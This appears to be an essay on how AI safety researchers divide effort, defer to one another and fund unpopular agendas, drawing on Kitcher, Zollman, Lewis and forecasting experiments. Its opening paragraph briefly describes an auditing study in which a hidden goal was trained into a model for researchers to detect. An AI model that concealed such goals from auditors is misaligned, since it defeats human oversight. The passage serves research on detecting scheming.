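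An experiment could show whether the community has a shared bias. Google DeepMind describes a study in which one team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to find it without being told what it was. Experimenters could prepare 20 models, give ten of them hidden goals, and ask researchers who study scheming and equally skilled outsiders to identify those ten. If the scheming researchers wrongly flagged six of the models without hidden goals and the outsiders only two, the scheming researchers would be too quick to see scheming. To test whether these researchers influence one another, the experimenters could have half of them work alone and show the other half a well-known colleague's verdicts first. If those who saw the verdicts repeated the colleague's mistakes more often than those who worked alone, that would be either herding on an interpretation or deference.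 Asking everyone for a private verdict first would help distinguish the two.

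## When does concentration harm a field, and what makes judgements more independent?

A field can put too many people on its best agenda, even if everyone is right that it is the best. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. In the story, only model-building could have revealed the structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

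### Sixty researchers and two agendas

Suppose 60 researchers can each work on agenda A or agenda B, and at most one agenda can succeed. With unlimited effort, A would have a 60 percent chance of success and B a 30 percent chance. Each additional person helps less than the one before. In Kitcher's simplest model, an agenda with *n* people succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k*, set to 0.05 here, measures how quickly the probability approaches *p* as people join.

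The first person on A raises the field's chance of success by 2.9 percentage points, but the 60th raises it by only 0.15. The first person on B would raise it by 1.5 points, about ten times as much. Some people should therefore move to B. If there are *N* researchers, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prospects of A and B, the best number to have on A is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

which is about 37 in this case.

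| What each researcher tries to do | People on A | People on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the more promising agenda | 60 | 0 | 57% |
| Win a prize for the discovery | 48 | 12 | 68% |
| Give the field its best chance | 37 | 23 | 71% |

The 23 people working on B don't have to believe that B is better. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that pursuing the weaker theory looks rational only when we think of a researcher as part of a community.

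The best split between A and B depends on the size of the field. Ten researchers should all work on A, but with 60, someone should work on B unless A is about 20 times as promising. This assumes that only one method can succeed, but Kitcher says that dropping the assumption leads to similar conclusions. If a field needs both agendas to succeed, as AI safety might, it has even more reason to divide its researchers between them.

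### Credit for being first

In the second row of the table, researchers care only about winning a prize, which goes to a randomly chosen person on the successful agenda. If all 60 work on A, each has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of winning. The first person to move to B would have a 1.5 percent chance. People keep moving until 12 are on B, and the field does much better than when everyone chose the more promising agenda.

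Science has a prize of this kind, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close others were. Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule helps society by spreading researchers efficiently across programmes.

But the prize-seekers still put 11 too many people on A, because each counts the chance of taking the prize from a colleague as a benefit, though it is worth nothing to the field. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines other ways the rule can fail and leave one programme with far too many people.

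Racing to be first can also make research worse. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, presents a model in which rewards for priority lead researchers to run smaller and less reliable studies. The effect is weaker when researchers who come second also get some credit.

Prizes probably work less well in AI safety than in Kitcher's example, where everyone can recognise a correct answer. When success takes years to establish, researchers who want credit have reason to follow evaluators' current opinions.

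### When a field should concentrate

Some agendas achieve little until enough people work on them. People on the same agenda can share tools and replicate each other's results, which is hard when everyone works on something different. In Kitcher's second model, which allows for this, an agenda's chance of success rises slowly at first as more people join, then quickly, and then levels off.

If each agenda needs 60 people to reach its full potential, the field has a 60 percent chance of success when everyone works on A. The 37–23 split, which was best before, gives a 50 percent chance.

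If each agenda needs only 15 people, the field can develop both fully and have a 90 percent chance of success. But researchers who each want the prize may all stay on A. When all 60 are on A, each has a 1 percent chance of winning, and anyone who moves to B alone has only a 0.4 percent chance. If the head of a ten-person laboratory moves everyone to B, each of them has a 2.2 percent chance, and the field's chance of success rises from 60 to 82 percent. Kitcher concludes that letting laboratory heads make such decisions can make a field more flexible. A funder could do the same by paying for a whole team.

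Short deadlines are another reason to concentrate. If each person has time to do only a fifth as much work, *k* in the first model falls to 0.01, and all 60 should work on A. A researcher who expects transformative AI within two years has a better reason to join the leading agenda than one who expects it in 20 years. But if forecasters share a mistake about timelines, a field may abandon its second agenda even though it had time for both.

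Disagreement also has costs outside the field. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes how tobacco interests funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, worries that scientists will agree about AI risks too slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. Cotra hopes agreement about AI can come soon enough to motivate serious technical standards. But people can agree that a risk is real and still work on different ways to reduce it.

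### How shared results can end exploration too early

In the cascade models, people go wrong because they see each other's choices but not each other's evidence. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* shows that a field can also go wrong when everyone shares all their results.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers compare an established treatment with a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to point slightly against it, an outcome with a 16 percent chance. After hearing both results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance that it is better at only 46 percent, so nobody tests it again or discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would have dropped only to 56 percent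 and run another test.

All four researchers are honest and reason correctly, but they get evidence about the new treatment only if somebody uses it. An AI safety agenda that everyone has left has the same problem, since nobody is producing the results that might bring people back.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, in which people shared results only with those they were linked to. Groups with fewer links were more likely to find the better option but took longer. Among six-person groups, the five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two.

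Wu and O'Connor cite Zollman's example of research on ulcers. In 1954, an influential but flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. They settled on acid as the cause of ulcers, and the theory that bacteria cause them did not recover until the 1980s. If fewer people had heard about the study, some might have continued to look for bacteria.

In simulations, limiting communication helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, so these results don't show that researchers should generally talk less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with different numbers. In Zollman's version, the old option worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. When the new option worked 51 percent of the time, six-person groups with few links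 beat fully linked ones by only about two percentage points. At 53 percent, the advantage disappeared, and having fewer links only slowed the groups down.

Experiments with people have also had mixed results. In one that Wu and O'Connor describe, teams of six had to build on earlier inventions. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to discover the most advanced technologies, while teams with fewer connections were much more likely to find them. But in another experiment, poorly connected groups generally did worse at solving problems.

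AI safety may resemble Zollman's hard case, because the field is fairly small and its agendas are difficult to compare. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community usually can't know which case it is in. Paying a few people to stay on an unpopular agenda would preserve exploration while still letting everyone else learn the results.

### The dispute over deference

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should defer almost completely. On this view, you should give your own impression of what is true no more weight than someone else's, and believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would imply. A shorter version, *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, adds that effective altruists and rationalists (a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings) defer too little.

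Deferring to experts is often good advice for an individual. Suppose a newcomer's own estimate of when AI will reach some milestone is typically wrong by 10 years, and the experts' consensus is typically wrong by four. If the errors are independent, she can forecast most accurately by giving the experts' consensus 86 percent of the weight and her own estimate the rest. Her forecast will then typically be wrong by 3.7 years.

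Now suppose a hundred newcomers do the same. The average of their forecasts is typically wrong by about 3.5 years, because every forecast contains the experts' mistake. If they had published their own estimates instead, and their errors were independent, the average would typically have been wrong by only one year. Although each newcomer is right to defer, the average then leaves out most of what the group knows.

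This argument for independent impressions weakens as people's errors become more correlated. If all the newcomers have read the same few blog posts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their own estimates will typically be wrong by about seven years. Anyone who wants a forecast would then do better to ignore the newcomers and ask the experts.

People also disagree about how often outsiders can beat the experts. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis says that outsiders can do so only if they can recognise the cases where the experts are wrong. One commenter thinks Yudkowsky and his circle have a very strong record, while Lewis sees one big success, on AI, and little else.

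That exception matters for AI forecasts. Todd found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated recent progress, so anyone who deferred to one of these groups would have been wrong too. Deferring to Kokotajlo would have worked better, but people would have had to pick him before they knew he was right.

### Stating both views

Lewis also recognises that deference can lead to double counting, and gives an example. Adam thinks a claim is 80 percent likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40 percent likely. Beatrice defers by averaging the two, and announces 60 percent. Charlie's own view is 40 percent, and he averages it with Adam's 80 and Beatrice's 60 to get 60 percent. The average of their original views is only 53 percent. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's view one and a half times, once directly and half again through Beatrice's announced figure.

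Beatrice could avoid this by saying that her own impression is 40 percent but that, having heard from Adam, she believes 60 percent. She can base her decisions on the more accurate 60 percent, while Charlie can use the 40 percent and avoid double counting. People in effective altruism call the 40 percent her *independent impression*. Lewis thinks this number is usually the more useful one to publish.

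Charlie might correct for the double counting himself, but he would have to know how much Beatrice had deferred. According to Richardson et al. (2025), the evidence is mixed on whether people watch for this kind of problem.

Someone without an impression of their own can say so. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests several ways to do this. For example, a person might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's *Biological Anchors* model after thinking for half an hour, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. Readers then know not to treat the result as a new model of AI progress.

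People can find it hard to tell which of their views are independent. A commenter on the post points out that people who think technical reasons convinced them may really be deferring to whoever gave those reasons. They may also have heard only the arguments their friends like to repeat. Two people can therefore report honest impressions that share the same error.

Another commenter, replying to Lewis, simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one after another. Individual guesses were most accurate when they were based about 78 percent on the crowd's average, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The simulation is unpublished and the exact figure depends on its assumptions, but the result illustrates why people may defer more than is good for the group.

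### Hiding other people's forecasts

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students estimated facts about Swiss geography and crime and could revise their estimates several times. Only some of the students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

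Farrell (2011) replied that individual students did become more accurate. In a much larger experiment, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that seeing others' estimates could improve the group's average too. This happened when everyone had about the same influence, because people with accurate estimates tended to revise them less and so pulled the others toward the truth. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average was more likely to get worse. AI timelines seem closer to this second case, since many people defer to the same few forecasters.

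The best evidence about real forecasts comes from *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, for which Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. For randomly chosen stocks, they prevented users from seeing other people's forecasts before making their own. The resulting consensus was more accurate, and Estimize then began hiding forecasts as a general policy.

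Hiding forecasts deprives each person of information that would have improved her own forecast. A website can avoid most of this loss by asking for a private forecast first, then showing everyone the results and letting them revise. It can publish the average of the first answers alongside the revised ones. Forecasters have to answer twice, but researchers get a record of what each person thought before seeing the consensus, which tests for herding usually lack.

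Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens. This protects the first forecasts from herding, but not later ones. It also delays the consensus, which is a problem for anyone who needs it for a decision that week. Hiding forecasts should work better for a new benchmark question than for the date of AGI, because users are likely to have read other people's AGI forecasts already.

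Research teams can make their judgements more independent by not comparing results until they finish. Wu and O'Connor describe how four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately to turn the same data into an image of a black hole. They compared their images only at the end, so their agreement was good evidence that the image was right. An AI safety funder could pay several teams to check an important result in the same way. This would cost several times as much as a single check, so it makes sense only for results that many people rely on.

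### Keeping score

Public records can reward people for being right instead of for agreeing, but the scoring rule matters. A prize for the closest forecast can reward people for disagreeing even when they know nothing. Suppose four forecasters all say that a benchmark score will be 20, and it turns out to be 30. Lena knows nothing about the benchmark, so she tosses a coin and says either 5 or 35. She has a 50 percent chance of winning the prize, while each of the others has a 12.5 percent chance.

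A website could instead reward people for how much they improve the group's average. Without Lena, the average is 20 and its squared error is 100. If she says 35, the average becomes 23 and the squared error falls to 49, so she gains 51 points. If she says 5, the squared error rises to 169 and she loses 69 points. On average she loses points by guessing, and someone who copies the consensus gets nothing.

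This rule is flawed too, because someone who is sure that the answer is 30 would gain the most by saying 70 if that brought the average to exactly 30. It would be better to score people on their own accuracy as well, over many questions. Neither score helps with questions about the 2030s until the outcomes are known.

### Funding unpopular work

A good but unusual proposal is more likely to be funded when several funders judge it independently. Suppose each funder has a 30 percent chance of supporting it. With four independent funders, the chance that at least one supports it is 76 percent, but it stays at 30 percent if all four rely on the same evaluator.

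Bad proposals get more chances too. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly supporting a worthless project, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of four will support it. This usually just wastes money, but it is more serious if the project could do harm, for example by publishing dangerous methods.

Independent funders may also choose the same popular agenda. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders coordinate, so that if one spends all its money on a topic, the rest can fund others. But coordination makes it easier for funders to adopt each other's opinions. They could limit this by sharing what they have funded but not their verdicts on the proposals they rejected.

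A single funder can also give most of its money to the leading theories and smaller amounts to the rest, as Wu and O'Connor recommend. They compare this to a good strategy for playing several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler should mostly play the machine that has done best so far but occasionally try the others, perhaps less often as she learns more.

Small grants to isolated people may achieve little if an agenda needs a critical mass of researchers. Researchers also can't easily change topics every year, because they depend on particular skills and equipment. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest long-term grants for groups that already do unpopular work. They also suggest compensating these researchers, who are less likely to discover anything and so take a career risk for everyone else's benefit.

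Applicants may present their work as unpopular to get funding, for example by giving familiar work a new name or defending an idea that others dropped for good reasons. Funders can reduce this problem by asking what a project would teach people if it failed, and by judging the quality of the work separately from the popularity of the topic. This takes more of their time, and they may still struggle to judge an agenda that few people understand.

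Wu and O'Connor also consider requiring companies to share their research. Companies can learn from public research while keeping their own results private, so they may discover that an agenda has failed while outsiders continue to work on it. But companies might do less research if competitors could use their results immediately. Wu and O'Connor suggest that companies could share their results after a delay, though this would be less useful in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

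Funding lotteries are useful when reviewers disagree about which ideas are promising. A funder might reject the clearly weak proposals, accept the few outstanding ones and choose among the rest at random. The funder could give popular approaches better odds without giving them all the money. The initial screening can still be biased, and some good projects will lose to worse ones by chance.

The case for lotteries and reserved grants rests mostly on models, so nobody knows how well they would work in AI safety. Running a lottery would help to answer that question, because only chance would separate the winners from the losers, and a funder could compare what the two groups had achieved a few years later.
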